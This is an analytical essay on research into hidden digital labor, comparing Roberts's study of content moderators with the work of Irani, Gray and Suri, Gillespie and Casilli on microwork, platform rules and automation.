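# Sarah T. Roberts and the Study of Hidden Digital Labor: Irani, Gray and Suri, Gillespie and Casilli

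## Roberts's interviews with content moderators

Sarah T. Roberts is an information scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies the people companies pay to screen what others post online. She named this work "commercial content moderation" and was, as far as she knew, the first academic to interview the people who do it. Other scholars have also studied labor that users of digital services seldom see. Lilly Irani has written about Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Mary L. Gray and Siddharth Suri use the term "ghost work" for paid human work that customers assume is automated. Tarleton Gillespie has examined how platforms make and enforce their rules, and Antonio Casilli has examined the human labor behind automation. These scholars often disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in whom they studied and how.

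Sites such as YouTube and Facebook depend on the text, images and video that their users post. Roberts's doctoral dissertation, *Behind the Screen* (2014), describes how companies check this material. At the time, YouTube alone was taking in 100 hours of video a minute. Software could catch banned words or copyrighted footage, but most images and video still needed a person's judgment. Some sites check posts before they appear, while others wait until a user flags them. Many companies pass the job to outsourcing firms, which often run call centers too.

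When Roberts began her research, scholars were already arguing about "digital labor", work that people do through or for digital platforms. Earlier, in 1973, the sociologist Daniel Bell had forecast an economy of knowledge work with better jobs and more leisure. Tiziana Terranova argued in 2000 that digital businesses draw their value from continuous, labor-intensive updating, some of which people do unpaid, as play. In 2010, Christian Fuchs distinguished direct knowledge workers, who make information goods for sale, from indirect ones, whose teaching, caring and everyday communication sustain the wage economy. Scholars still dispute whether users' unpaid activity counts as labor. Paid moderators had no obvious place in this debate. Roberts placed them in both of Fuchs's categories, because they need the cultural and linguistic skill of direct workers but pass along or block other people's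 material instead of making their own.

### Naming the work

In the summer of 2010 Roberts, then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, read a short New York Times story about people in rural Iowa who screened images for a living. Their employer, Caleris, ran call centers. Workers at a similar firm earned $8 to $12 an hour to review pages of 300 pictures at a time and flag the pornographic, violent or illegal ones. Some firms had begun to offer them counseling. Roberts sent the story to friends, colleagues and professors, all longtime internet users, and none had heard of the job. Some asked whether computers did that work, she recalled years later in *Behind the Screen*, a talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, where she gave it. She reasoned that if specialists did not know about the work, companies probably meant to keep it hidden.

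Roberts needed a new term because "moderator" already referred to the volunteers who had kept order in online communities for decades, sometimes on commercial services. Jacobin's *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew*, a review of her later book, contrasts the hidden workers she studied with these volunteers, whom members knew and accepted as necessary.

One of Roberts's interviewees, Melinda Green, had moderated both as a volunteer and for pay (the names of interviewees and their firms are pseudonyms). She had volunteered on a blogging site, in a forum where white people discussed their own racism. Members had to accept the forum's guidelines before joining. Green and her fellow moderators rewrote the guidelines when new problems came up, warned offenders and suggested things for them to read. Then, in 2007, the news company YouNews hired her to police its comment sections, where she could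 only delete or report comments. She called it "a very disempowering job". The word "commercial" in Roberts's term "commercial content moderation" marks this difference, since paid moderators apply a company's rules for the company's purposes and have little power to change them.

### Seven interviews and four arrangements

Roberts struggled to find moderators who would talk. She put up flyers in the Iowa towns where Caleris operated and spoke to the local librarians, but nobody volunteered. Personal contacts then led her to Green and to an executive at the same news company. An acquaintance of an acquaintance moderated for a large Silicon Valley firm, which Roberts calls MegaTech, and that connection led to three interviews. Finally, she sent unsolicited messages to moderation companies. The chief operations officer of one, the Canadian firm "OnlineExperts", agreed to talk and gave her a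 list of staff, from which she interviewed a moderator in Scotland. In total, she interviewed five moderators and two managers between June 2012 and January 2013, all of them from Western countries.

Roberts's interviews were long and loosely structured, with thirteen prepared questions ranging from how the moderators had found the job to how it made them feel. She did not ask about the worst thing they had seen, because she did not want to do further harm. Several of the moderators were breaking nondisclosure agreements by speaking to her. She coded the transcripts by theme, comparing each with the others and with her notes. This is the procedure of grounded theory, in which the researcher builds an explanation from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis to test.

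Her other source was the industry's own publicity. Every few months she searched Google for companies selling moderation and closely read their websites, including the pictures. Caleris advertised with red barns and the slogan "Outsource to Iowa — not India". MicroSourcing, a firm in the Philippines, praised its staff's grasp of Western slang and offered clients a service called "Virtual Captives". Roberts concluded that such firms were selling their workers' cultural background along with their time. That seems right about how the firms marketed themselves, though their websites are poor evidence of what happens at work.

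From these materials she distinguished four working arrangements.

| Arrangement | Worksite | Employment status | Pay | People Roberts interviewed by 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | At the company whose site needs moderation | Anything from full employee to short-term contractor on another firm's payroll | Usually the best of the four | Four moderators, one executive |
| Boutique (a specialist in moderation or brand management) | The firm's offices, or workers' homes around the world | Permanent staff or contractors | About ten dollars an hour at OnlineExperts | One moderator, one executive |
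| Call center | Large centers, often open around the clock, with the Philippines in the lead | Employees of the outsourcing firm | Varies by country; low and hourly in the United States | None |
| Microlabor website | Anywhere with an internet connection | No employment relationship; one task at a time | As little as one cent per image | None |

For call centers, Roberts relied on company publicity and press reports. For microlabor, she used task listings from Mechanical Turk and the journalist Adrian Chen's 2012 reporting in Gawker on people who moderated Facebook posts through oDesk, a freelance marketplace. She could describe how these two arrangements were set up, but had not heard from anyone who worked in them.

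The categories are also imprecise. "In-house" is supposed to describe where a person works, but Green, whose employer Roberts lists as in-house, moderated from her home in Los Angeles. The term also indicates very little about who pays the moderators, since those at MegaTech worked on its campus but were employed by the hour by outside contracting companies. Companies also combine arrangements. During one interviewee's year at MegaTech, management sent spam and pornography, which he estimated made up 60 to 70 percent of the videos, to a team in India.

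### What the moderators described

Max Breen was 24 and had a history degree. His job applications, including one to run a cash register in a pizza place, drew only one response, a contracting firm's offer to interview him for MegaTech. He judged videos that users had flagged. They arrived in batches of ten, with each video broken into about thirty small stills so that he seldom had to watch all of it, and he pressed a key for the rule that applied. He got through 1,500 to 2,000 videos a day. His friend and successor Josh Santos compared the job to factory work.

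Breen's contract ran for a year. After three months off, he could return for one more year, and then he had to leave. The job did not provide him with health insurance. Every day the moderators walked past a climbing wall in MegaTech's lobby that they could not use because the company's insurance did not cover them. This bothered Breen, though he admitted it was petty to mind. While he was there, two contractors got permanent jobs, one of them an Arabic speaker with a master's degree who had apparently been promised the job from the start. Santos had seen colleagues take on extra projects in the hope of staying, but the company let them go.

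The company was one of the richest in the industry and could not do without content moderation, but it staffed the work with limited-term contracts. Santos reported management's explanation that nobody should do the work for longer than a year, and Breen thought this had some merit. Roberts is more suspicious. She argues that constant turnover makes it hard for workers to organize and distances the company from any harm that appears after their contracts end. Both explanations could be true, but Roberts did not interview anyone who had designed the policy, so she is inferring the motive from its effects.

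The harm is the hardest part of the testimony to interpret. Breen said the job never got to him too badly, but also that he put on weight, drank more, and at one point tried to break up with his girlfriend, who made him talk until he saw that his real trouble was work. Footage from the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 had affected him most. Santos described one of the least stressful years of his life, but said in the same interview that the sound of someone screaming or crying stayed with him. Caitlyn Brooks, three months into the job, thought she was "pretty fine", but felt worse after a group session with the company's psychologists. Roberts noticed this pattern in all three. She suggests that being good at the job depends on coping, so moderators who admit distress are also admitting that they are failing at it. This is plausible and fits Breen's story well, but it is hard to disprove because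 a moderator who says she is fine could be hiding distress or telling the truth.

The worst material was a burden, but moderators could sometimes use it to help people. Breen could send images of child abuse straight to a US center for missing and exploited children, and he said that knowing this kept people from quitting on the spot. Santos had sped up the procedure for passing suicide threats to the authorities, who credited the team with preventing nine deaths. Santos also wondered how many of those people had become suicidal because of bullying on MegaTech.

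Companies told their moderators to keep the detailed rules confidential, arguing that users who knew them would post material that barely complied. Roberts adds a less flattering reason, that publishing the rules would reveal what people try to upload. Apart from any agreement they had signed, moderators also kept the details from partners and friends because they did not want to burden them.

In the book chapter *Commercial Content Moderation: Digital Laborers' Dirty Work*, Roberts (2016) argues that secrecy also affects users. Because good moderation leaves no trace, users who come across a racist video take it for a piece of the surrounding culture that happened to end up on the site, when someone may have reviewed it and decided to let it stay. MegaTech's rules did not by default treat blackface as hate speech. Breen objected at the weekly policy meetings and said he had "probably ten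 meltdowns" about it. The policy team listened each time but did not change the rules.

Roberts argues that the policy team was protecting the brand and the traffic that popular videos bring to advertisers. Her strongest evidence comes from Rick Roth, a 55-year-old executive at OnlineExperts and former moderator, who openly described the firm's business as brand protection. When a snack company posted an image in support of gay rights and got 20,000 comments in four hours, many of them abusive, it called in his staff to clean up. His employees also wrote cheerful posts on clients' pages, sometimes posing as ordinary customers. Roth said free speech was not an issue because a commercial site is private property.

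The MegaTech evidence is more mixed. Santos said the company had no rule against videos from foreign terrorist organizations until a newspaper embarrassed it, which supports Roberts. But he also said that graphic footage from Syria stayed up while very similar footage from Mexico's drug war came down, which he attributed to one member of the policy team who cared passionately about the Middle East. Brooks, who applied the same rule, did not know the reason for it. Brand protection explains what OnlineExperts sold, and it was probably the main consideration at MegaTech too, but personal conviction and inconsistency seem to have decided some cases there. Moderators at the bottom of the hierarchy were badly placed to tell which of these lay behind a decision.

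### The Manila fieldwork

In her 2014 dissertation, Roberts knew of the lowest-status moderators only from what her interviewees said about them. Breen thought outsourcing to India or the Philippines could not work, because staff there would take down family beach photos. Santos complained about the Indian team's decisions, though he conceded that MegaTech had not trained them as thoroughly. Roberts wrote that she wanted to go to the Philippines to hear from the workers her interviewees had dismissed.

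Roberts went to Manila. In *Meet the people who scar themselves to clean up our social media*, an article for the Canadian magazine Maclean's, she described a nondescript office tower there at night, one of many that house outsourcing firms. *Behind the screen* (Roberts, 2019), the book that grew out of her dissertation, has a full chapter on the city, titled "Modern heroes".

In a review of the book, the political scientist H. Guney Akgul reports that Roberts interviewed five moderators for that chapter in Eastwood City, a business district of Metro Manila. They handled profiles for a dating app. One gave the quota as 150 tickets an hour, or 24 seconds each, and another remembered a quota of 100. Their team had shrunk from 105 people to 24. The moderators blamed cheaper competition from India. Caleris had also named India in the slogan it used to sell the services of Iowans.

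The young Californians Roberts interviewed had compared their situation with that of the permanent staff down the hall. In Manila, people took moderation work when they could not get the more sought-after call-center jobs, and some of Roberts's informants named low pay and insecurity, rather than the images, as the worst part of the work, according to Jacobin. Roberts traces the industry's location to American rule, which left the Philippines with a workforce fluent in American English, and to special economic zones, which now supply foreign clients with reliable power and bandwidth. The dissertation had based a version of this argument on advertising copy. For the book, Roberts also draws on interviews with people who work under the quotas, although five moderators from one district are a small sample of what was already the world's largest call-center workforce.

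### How far the interviews reach

Interviews like these are good evidence of how a workplace runs. Breen had left MegaTech almost a year before he spoke to Roberts, Santos was in his last week and Brooks was new. All three described the same queues, the same policy team and the same short contracts. Where their accounts differ, it is often because the workplace had changed. Breen remembered a close team that played board games after work, but by Santos's time the team no longer ate lunch together. Santos said this was because they were competing for the few permanent posts. A survey of job satisfaction would have missed both the change and his explanation for it.

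They cannot tell us how common any of it is. Nobody can work out from a dozen or so people what share of moderators drink more, sleep badly or recover within a year. The way Roberts found them makes extrapolation harder still. Breen had recommended Santos for the job, so the MegaTech interviewees were in part a circle of friends, and the moderator in Scotland came from a list that his or her own boss had drawn up. Roberts knew this. She cites the methodologist Irving Seidman, for whom in-depth interviewing gives up representativeness in exchange for a full account of individual experience, and she is frank about who is missing: the Iowans, the call-center workers she had not yet met, and anyone followed for long enough to show lasting effects. (Akgul lists rural Iowa among the places where Roberts interviewed moderators for the book. In 2014 she was still describing the workers there as people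 she had been unable to reach.)

Even the size of the workforce is uncertain. At the CFR event, Roberts presented the figure of more than 100,000 commercial content moderators as a rough, perhaps conservative, estimate. She started from the tens of thousands that Google and Facebook acknowledged and allowed for everyone else. The Social Science Research Council's description of the book gives the figure as if it were a count. Without a reliable total or a random sample of the workforce, there is no rate of injury to report.

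Later testimony from moderators has mostly matched what Roberts heard. *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025), from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, draws on two years of interviews with moderators around the world and describes them as exhausted, traumatized and underpaid. This makes it unlikely that Roberts just happened to interview a few unlucky people, although reporters also hear mainly from those with something to tell. The largest gap in her own material concerns the people who moderate for pennies through microlabor websites. They disappear after finishing a task and may never learn whose site they were moderating. Roberts called them the most anonymous of all, and at the end of her dissertation she was still asking who they were and where in the world they lived.

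## Tools, surveys and fieldwork on paid online tasks: Irani, Gray and Suri

Since 2008 Lilly Irani, now at the University of California, San Diego, has worked with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of the microlabor websites that Roberts's interviews had not covered. Mary L. Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, both of Microsoft Research, surveyed and visited workers on Mechanical Turk and three other platforms. For most of these workers, moderation was one kind of task among many, if they did it at all. A worker might also transcribe audio, tag pictures of furniture or answer a marketing survey.

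### How a Mechanical Turk task works

A client, whom Amazon calls a requester, writes a short description of a task, sets a price and posts it, often hundreds of copies at a time. Requesters can also use software to post tasks through a set of commands called an application programming interface (API). Workers browse the list, pick a task, complete it and submit the result. The requester then reviews the work, as Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*. The worker gets the money only if the requester accepts the work. Amazon lets requesters keep the work they reject, which gives them a financial reason to reject good work, according to Irani (2025) in *Turkopticon*, her history of a project to help these workers.

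A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, the percentage of their tasks that requesters have accepted. Many requesters admit only workers with high ratings, so a worker who loses pay for one job may also lose the chance to do others. Rejections lower the rating most for workers with short records. If 100 tasks are rejected, a worker with 900 accepted tasks and no earlier rejections drops from 100 percent to 90, while one with 200,000 stays above 99.9. Irani reports that newcomers whose ratings fell this way could lose access to most of the site and had to take the worst-paid tasks to raise them again.

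On October 20, 2011, Roberts saved a screenshot of a Mechanical Turk listing that paid one cent for viewing a potentially offensive image and making a decision about it. To earn $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage, a worker would have had to judge 725 images an hour, or about one every five seconds. That is nearly five times the quota of 150 tickets an hour that one of Roberts's Manila moderators remembered. The calculation leaves out unpaid time spent looking for tasks and any work the requester rejects. A single listing cannot show what moderators usually earned, but across all kinds of tasks, only 4 percent of Mechanical Turk workers make more than $7.25 an hour, according to Gray and Suri (2019) in *Ghost Work Reader's Guide*. Amazon's terms classify the workers as independent contractors, to whom US minimum-wage law does not apply.

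### Turkopticon

Irani worked as a designer at Google for four years before she went to graduate school. In 2008, for a graduate course, she posted a survey on Mechanical Turk asking workers to draft a bill of rights. Their answers "diverged wildly", Irani writes on her project page, but many agreed that they had little recourse when a requester withheld pay. She sketched a tool for rating requesters, and the programmer Six Silberman helped her build it.

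Turkopticon is a browser extension that shows workers one another's reviews of requesters as they browse Amazon's listings. Workers score requesters on communication, fairness, promptness and generosity of pay. Before Turkopticon, requesters could check a worker's approval rating, but workers knew nothing about a requester beyond the task description.

Roberts asked people about their jobs, while Irani added a tool, Turkopticon, to Amazon's Mechanical Turk and learned from how people responded. She describes some of these responses in *Difference Work*, a published conversation with Sengul-Jones. Workers ran their own forums, trained newcomers and advised requesters on task design for free, partly because they feared that requesters would leave. Journalists called Mechanical Turk a "digital sweatshop" and Turkopticon "union 2.0". Workers objected that such stories made the designers into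 rescuers and ignored the workers' skill, and some noticed that the publicity attracted new requesters looking for cheap labor. An outside interviewer would probably have missed much of this. But Irani has a stake in the project, and her 2025 history consists largely of statements by its organizers, one of whom reviewed the text. It includes Amazon's side only as the organizers report it.

At its peak, 20,000 workers used Turkopticon each month. But after ten years, Irani concluded that helping one another through the site had not led workers to organize against the rules that harmed them. Amazon had done nothing about the problems the reviews documented. She came to believe that the company was relying on her volunteers, who were burning out, to repair its marketplace for free. The forums were not much better places to start a campaign. Many had split off from older forums after quarrels,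 and workers were afraid that discussing their rights would set off what they called "mega-drama". Organizing also took time they needed for earning. These obstacles all seem real, but the history of one tool cannot show which mattered most.

In 2019 Irani used a grant to start handing Turkopticon over to workers. She invited everyone who had ever contributed to it, and forty workers took part in workshops on its future. From then on only Mechanical Turk workers could vote on key decisions. They chose to train their own organizers instead of hiring one, and Sherry Stanley, a worker in rural West Virginia, became the first to lead the project. The software was harder to hand over. Irani tried to have two workers taught to maintain it, but the skills take years to learn, and sympathetic engineers now maintain it under the workers' direction.

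When the new committee surveyed workers in 2020, the great majority agreed that "mass rejections", in which a requester refuses a whole batch of finished work, were unfair. The committee asked Amazon to limit how many rejections could count against a worker's rating when a requester rejects everything, and suggested ten a day. It did not ask Amazon to abolish rejections, because workers accepted that some people do bad work. A few thousand people signed the petition. Amazon met with the committee but did not change the rule.

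In 2022 a company called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. Six months later, the organizers say, Amazon's representatives admitted that AI Insights had made a coding error, but Amazon refused to compensate the workers. The unpaid wages came to only about $700, so most of the harm was probably to workers' ratings, and therefore to their access to other work.

### Hidden workers and visible engineers

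Irani's essay "The Cultural Work of Microwork" (2015) is about the people who work through Amazon Mechanical Turk. She explains to Sengul-Jones that Amazon launched the service alongside its cloud storage and computing services and called it "artificial artificial intelligence". With a few lines of code, a programmer can call on thousands of people without knowing anything about them. Irani argues that this arrangement shapes ideas about who is creative. Because the workers are out of sight, the programmer who combines their answers looks like a technological wizard, while other people assume the workers are unskilled, if they think of them at all. Start-ups also have a good financial reason to keep their workers in the background, since investors value technology companies more highly than labor companies, expecting them to grow without matching increases in cost.

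Irani had once helped do this herself. Google employed people in India to check whether advertisements led to pornography or alcohol sales, and she had to design the page that told advertisers about the check without revealing that humans carried it out. In a later book review, *What is digital labor and how does it change us?*, Irani (2021) traces the division back to early computing, when scientists got the credit and the human "computers" who worked for them did not.

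Irani's evidence about how engineers see themselves comes mainly from her years among them, and she does not measure how common the attitude is. But Gray found something similar. When she asked people who posted tasks what they knew about the workers, one replied, "Why would I want to know that!?"

Irani argues that companies hide workers because their existence would undermine a claim to automation, whereas Roberts argues that companies hide moderators to avoid revealing what users try to upload. Both motives could apply to a social media company that wants to appear free of offensive material and to be seen as technically advanced.

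### The evidence for "Ghost Work"

In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) draw on a five-year study with more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses from the United States and India. They chose four platforms that treat workers differently. An earlier paper from the project, *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016), reports the figures for the first part of the research.

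| Platform | Who runs it and what it offers | Survey respondents | Interviews in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Amazon; a public marketplace for small tasks | 451 | 62 |
| Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) | Microsoft; a similar marketplace for its own use | 684 | 33 |
| LeadGenius | A start-up; sales research for businesses | 188 | 21 |
| Amara | A nonprofit; captions and translations for videos | 168 | 2 |

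Surveys on Mechanical Turk tend to reach people who like doing surveys, so the team also hid theirs inside other jobs. Someone who had just sorted ten emails, for example, would be offered extra pay to answer the survey. In India the researchers visited workers at home, watched them at their computers and joined them at temples, mosques and cricket grounds. For much of the fieldwork they spent about 40 hours a week with a core group of 40 people. Their evidence is far broader than Roberts's, and readers can use it to distinguish common experiences from rare ones. The study also has limits, since the survey was only in English and Gray and Suri worked for the company that ran UHRS, one of the four platforms. That connection probably got them access to UHRS that an outsider would not have had.

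The fieldwork showed that workers collaborated, contrary to the usual picture of isolated individuals at their screens. They helped friends open accounts, told one another about good requesters and sometimes did tasks together. Kala, a mother of two in Bangalore who checked phrases for adult content on UHRS, would call in her teenage sons to explain English slang.

Yin and colleagues tried to find out how common such contact was. In August and September 2015 they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to invent a nickname, exchange it with any other workers they knew and enter the nicknames they received. Of the 10,354 people who completed the task, 1,389, or 13.4 percent, were linked to another worker. About 90 percent of the links involved online forums. Workers used some forums mainly to share news of well-paid tasks, while on others they also talked about their lives.

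These results show less contact among workers than the fieldwork suggests. Recruitment probably explains part of the difference, because the team found some of its interviewees in India through forums and other workers' referrals, which favor people with contacts. The map also misses some contact, since swapping nicknames took effort and earned nothing extra, and 59 percent of participants said they regularly used a forum. It seems likely that most workers got information from others but only a minority had anything like colleagues. Yin and colleagues consider their sample close to a census of active workers. That is hard to reconcile with Irani's figure of 20,000 monthly Turkopticon users, so either many workers ignored the mapping task or the two counts define a worker differently.

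Gray and Suri also asked people why they did this work. Across the four platforms, between 46 and 71 percent gave money as their main reason. The rest mentioned learning something, filling free time or being their own boss. Workers outside the United States were less likely to put money first. Gray and Suri suggest that Indians who can afford a computer and a connection, and who know enough English, often have some financial security already. Asra, a doctor's wife in Hyderabad with an engineering degree, first said she worked for "money, money, money", then explained she wanted to buy her family gifts and to feel part of something. Lakshya, who was paralyzed from the waist down after an accident, turned to UHRS after a year of rejections from employers, because nobody online could see his disability.

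The book sometimes overstates how well the work pays. Gray and Suri write that experienced workers can match the hourly wages of ordinary service jobs. Yet Joan, an experienced worker in Houston who cared for her elderly mother, made roughly $40 in a ten-hour day, or about $4 an hour. The 4 percent figure also comes from Gray and Suri. Their claim fits India better. Kumuda, who lived in Chennai, earned about $350 a month, mostly on Mechanical Turk, which made her the highest earner in her town.

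### The last mile of automation

Gray and Suri explain the demand for ghost work with the "paradox of automation's last mile". The last mile is the part of a job that people can do but software still cannot. Engineers automate part of a job and then hire people for the cases that the software gets wrong. The engineers use these people's answers as examples to improve the software, and the task shrinks or disappears. By then the engineers have thought of a more ambitious use for the software, where it makes new mistakes, so they hire people again. The attempt to remove human labor therefore keeps creating more of it, usually as temporary work.

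Gray and Suri use content moderation as one of their main examples. Social media companies filter what they can automatically and send harder cases to people like Joan, whose decisions help improve the filters. Gray and Suri also describe a woman in Hyderabad who compares two photographs of an Uber driver because he has shaved off his beard and the software no longer recognizes him. They reconstructed this job from what they knew of similar work, without having watched anyone do it. Their historical example is the textile mills of nineteenth-century Massachusetts, which paid farm families to make by hand the shirt decorations that machines could not make.

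Such cases show that automation has often created temporary jobs, but they cannot prove Gray and Suri's claim that it always will. More recent experience at least partly fits their account. By 2024 Mechanical Turk was no longer the main place where people labeled data for AI, but the work had spread to many other platforms, and Turkopticon's organizers decided to support data workers on all of them. This does not settle whether automation will eventually end the work.

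### Compared with Roberts's moderators

Roberts's moderators at MegaTech worked on one company's premises and were on another's payroll, but they knew the names of both. A Mechanical Turk worker may have dozens of requesters in a week. None of them is legally an employer, and Amazon, which sets the rules, denies being one too. Irani raises the possibility of treating Amazon and the requester as joint employers, but warns that the legal battle could take decades. The contrast with MegaTech comes from how companies arrange the work, so a larger sample would not remove it. It is weaker on UHRS, where Kala got her tasks through an outsourcing company that supplied staff to Microsoft.

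Roberts called workers on microlabor sites the most isolated moderators. She based this on how the sites operate. The forums show that she overstated it, though the mapping study suggests that it is true of many workers. Isolation was also different at MegaTech, where Breen and Santos had colleagues in the same room but kept what they saw from friends and partners. Mechanical Turk workers could discuss their tasks online with thousands of strangers but might not know who had hired them.

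The studies differ most on harm. Roberts's interviewees talked about disturbing videos and the difficulty of admitting distress, while Irani's organizers talk about rejected work and lost access. In a national survey that Gray and Suri ran with the Pew Research Center in 2016, 30 percent of gig workers said they had gone unpaid for a job at least once. Much of this difference comes from whom each researcher sampled. Breen watched flagged videos all day, including war footage, and could not switch to transcribing receipts. When Joan moderated, she mostly reviewed nude photographs. She called this some of her best-paid work, and she could pick other tasks. People who found such images unbearable would have avoided them or left, so a survey of all kinds of task workers would tend to miss those people. Pay also mattered to moderators in ordinary offices, and some in Manila considered the pay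 worse than the images.

The same caution applies to what people liked about the work. The young graduates at MegaTech hoped for a permanent place in the technology industry and took some pride in reporting child abuse or preventing a suicide. Many of Gray and Suri's informants were caring for children or parents, or had faced discrimination in offices, and they valued choosing their hours and staying at home. These are mostly differences between the people, though MegaTech's contractors could not have moderated from home even if they had wanted to, and Mechanical Turk had no permanent jobs to hope for.

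Roberts first wanted to make moderators known, as a step toward better conditions. Gray and Suri propose a safety net that does not depend on hours or place of work, reputations that workers can take from one platform to another, and penalties for clients who do not pay. According to Harvard Law School's *the hidden labor supporting algorithms*, Gray said at an event that employees of large technology companies should demand universal healthcare. She and Suri also want platforms to help workers collaborate, as they had seen LeadGenius and Amara do. LeadGenius had a minimum wage, mentors and a route to full-time jobs, and Amara let people choose between paid and volunteer work. Irani puts more faith in workers organizing for themselves. She had dealt with a single platform for over a decade, and its owner would not cancel rejections that it admitted were unfair.

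## Platform rules and theories of automation: Gillespie and Casilli

Neither the moderators at MegaTech nor the workers on Mechanical Turk could change the rules they worked under, such as those on blackface and mass rejections respectively. Tarleton Gillespie, a media scholar, studies how social media companies write and enforce such rules. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist of labor in France, asks why so much human work remains in services that companies present as automatic. Both rely more on theory than Roberts, Irani, Gray and Suri do, and Casilli also makes a prediction about automation that events since 2025 have begun to test.

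### Moderation as the product

In *Custodians of the Internet*, Gillespie (2018) argues that moderation is the real business of a site, or a large part of it, though people often think of it as cleaning up afterward. He defines a platform as a service that hosts and organizes what users share, makes little of that content itself, and processes data for profit. He adds moderation to this definition, arguing that a platform could not survive without it and would not be a platform.

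Gillespie also calls moderation "the commodity that platforms offer". People could already publish on the open web, so a platform has to offer a better experience of what they publish. In 2003 the online celebrity Tila Tequila moved to the newcomer MySpace after Friendster had deleted her profile five times, bringing forty thousand followers with her. In 2016 Google, Salesforce and Disney decided against buying Twitter, and some financial journalists wondered whether harassment on the site had made it unsellable. These cases show that a company can lose by moderating too much or too little, but not how much moderation matters compared with everything else users and buyers consider. Gillespie's definition of a platform cannot show this either, because it already includes moderation. His better evidence is the money, time and staff that companies devote to moderation.

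Companies still play down content moderation, partly because their founders believe in openness and partly to avoid responsibility for what users post. A member of YouTube's policy team told Gillespie that ideally the job would be to "turn the lights on and off and sweep the floors", but that gray cases always came up. The title of Gillespie's book, *Custodians of the Internet*, plays on this image. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) notes that the title is ambivalent about the labor, since a custodian can be a janitor or a guardian.

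Gillespie works from published rules, public disputes and interviews with policy staff. His opening case is "Napalm Girl", the 1972 photograph of a naked, burned child running from an attack in Vietnam. In September 2016 the Norwegian journalist Tom Egeland posted it on Facebook, which deleted it and suspended him twice. Facebook also removed the picture when the newspaper Aftenposten and the country's prime minister posted it, and reversed its decision only after more than a week. Gillespie argues that a paid reviewer almost certainly made the deletion and applied the rules correctly, although much of the press thought it was thoughtless or automatic. Reuters later reported that Facebook's trainers had used the photograph as an example of what to remove.

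Gillespie does not think the rule was stupid. Editors at the Associated Press argued about the girl's nudity in 1972 and first released a lightly airbrushed version. But Facebook now makes such choices for more than a billion people, most of whom never encounter the rules.

### Who wrote the rule, and who applied it

When a platform deletes a post, Roberts would ask who reviewed it, how many seconds the decision took and what else the reviewer had seen that day, while Gillespie asks who wrote the rule and whose values it follows. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian US think tank, therefore treats his book as a study of private governance, in which companies set the rules for something like a public square.

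Gillespie devotes a chapter, "The Human Labor of Moderation", to the workers, and writes that reviewers must make fine distinctions while viewing material that traumatizes them. He also credits Adrian Chen's 2014 Wired report on moderators in the Philippines. But in his main argument, he treats the workers' labor chiefly as one reason moderation is expensive and hard to get right, whereas Roberts treats the harm to them as the problem to be solved.

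Roberts and Gillespie also spoke to people at different levels. Breen and Santos worked below the policy team, and Roberts concluded from their accounts that it was protecting the brand. Gillespie talked to people in such teams and found them "genuinely committed to their work". A policy manager at Flickr complained of engineers who never imagined how people might abuse their tools. But Gillespie also criticizes the companies. He notes that most of their employees are white, male and highly educated, and that they tend to apply American ideas about free speech in other countries. He argues that when a company speaks of "our values", it means whatever compromise will satisfy advertisers, users and the law.

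Policy staff know better than moderators why a rule exists, but they have more reason to describe it favorably. Gillespie's account still fits the mixed evidence from MegaTech, where commercial pressure and personal conviction both seemed to shape decisions.

"Hidden" also means different things in the two books. Gillespie is mainly concerned with hidden decisions, which some users notice much more than others. He writes that he has never had a post deleted, but that drag queens, sex educators and human rights activists regularly do. Roberts is concerned with workers who are hidden mainly from the users they serve. She interviewed moderators near a Manila mall where, Jacobin reports, a monument to the outsourcing industry shows three figures carrying headsets and briefcases. Gillespie limits his study to Western platforms that work mostly in English, and he says less about places like this.

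### Casilli's three kinds of digital labor

Casilli's *En attendant les robots* came out in 2019, and an updated English edition, *Waiting for Robots*, followed in January 2025. The title recalls Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, in which Godot never comes. Casilli argues that automation usually moves work instead of abolishing it. In *Cannibale machine*, a review of the French edition, Gibert (2019) gives the example of the cash machine, which leaves customers to do part of the teller's job.

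Casilli divides digital labor into three kinds. On-demand work includes driving for Uber or delivering meals for Foodora. Microwork includes the small tasks on Mechanical Turk. He estimates that around a hundred million people do microwork, 260,000 of them in France. "Networked social labor" is his term for the unpaid posting, commenting and liking that people do on social media.

Casilli counts users' unpaid activity as labor because the platforms' owners profit from it. A like helps the company rank a post, and what it reveals about the user helps the company sell advertising. Software can also learn from it as an example. Facebook earned $55 billion from advertising in 2018, and without its users' activity it would have had very little to sell.

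Casilli argues that liking a post is work. Many people will object that users do it freely and for fun, and can stop whenever they want. He replies that a pleasant task can still be work, and that social media is often not pleasant. He cites fieldwork in which young people from working-class families called Facebook a chore that they kept up to control what others showed of them. His main reply concerns click farms, businesses that pay people to like and follow pages. If the person in the click farm is working, he reasons, so is the ordinary user who presses the same button.

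This argument proves less than Casilli wants. A professional footballer is at work and someone playing in the park is not, though both kick a ball. Paid and unpaid clicks are not quite equivalent either, because clients buy fake likes to pass them off as real ones, and real ones are worth faking only because nobody paid for them. But click farms do show that clicks have a price. In India a click cost about 0.8 cents in 2019, and Facebook users were giving an estimated 4.3 billion likes a day. At that price, a year of likes would have cost about $12.6 billion. No company would pay that much, but the sum suggests why Casilli wants platforms to share the proceeds with users by funding an income for everyone. Gibert answers that users already get a valuable service for free and may well think it a good deal.

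Casilli's case is stronger for moderation itself. In the 1990s and after, thousands of AOL's users ran and moderated its forums in exchange for free access. In *Préface*, his introduction to the French translation of Roberts's book, Casilli (2020) recounts how 14,000 of them decided that their work was worth much more and brought a class action, which AOL settled for $15 million in 2010. Although the settlement was not a ruling, these people were plainly doing a job. Casilli concludes that moderation became paid work largely because moderators fought for pay, and that the big platforms would gladly have kept relying on volunteers. This complicates Roberts's distinction between volunteer and commercial moderation, since a company can profit from both.

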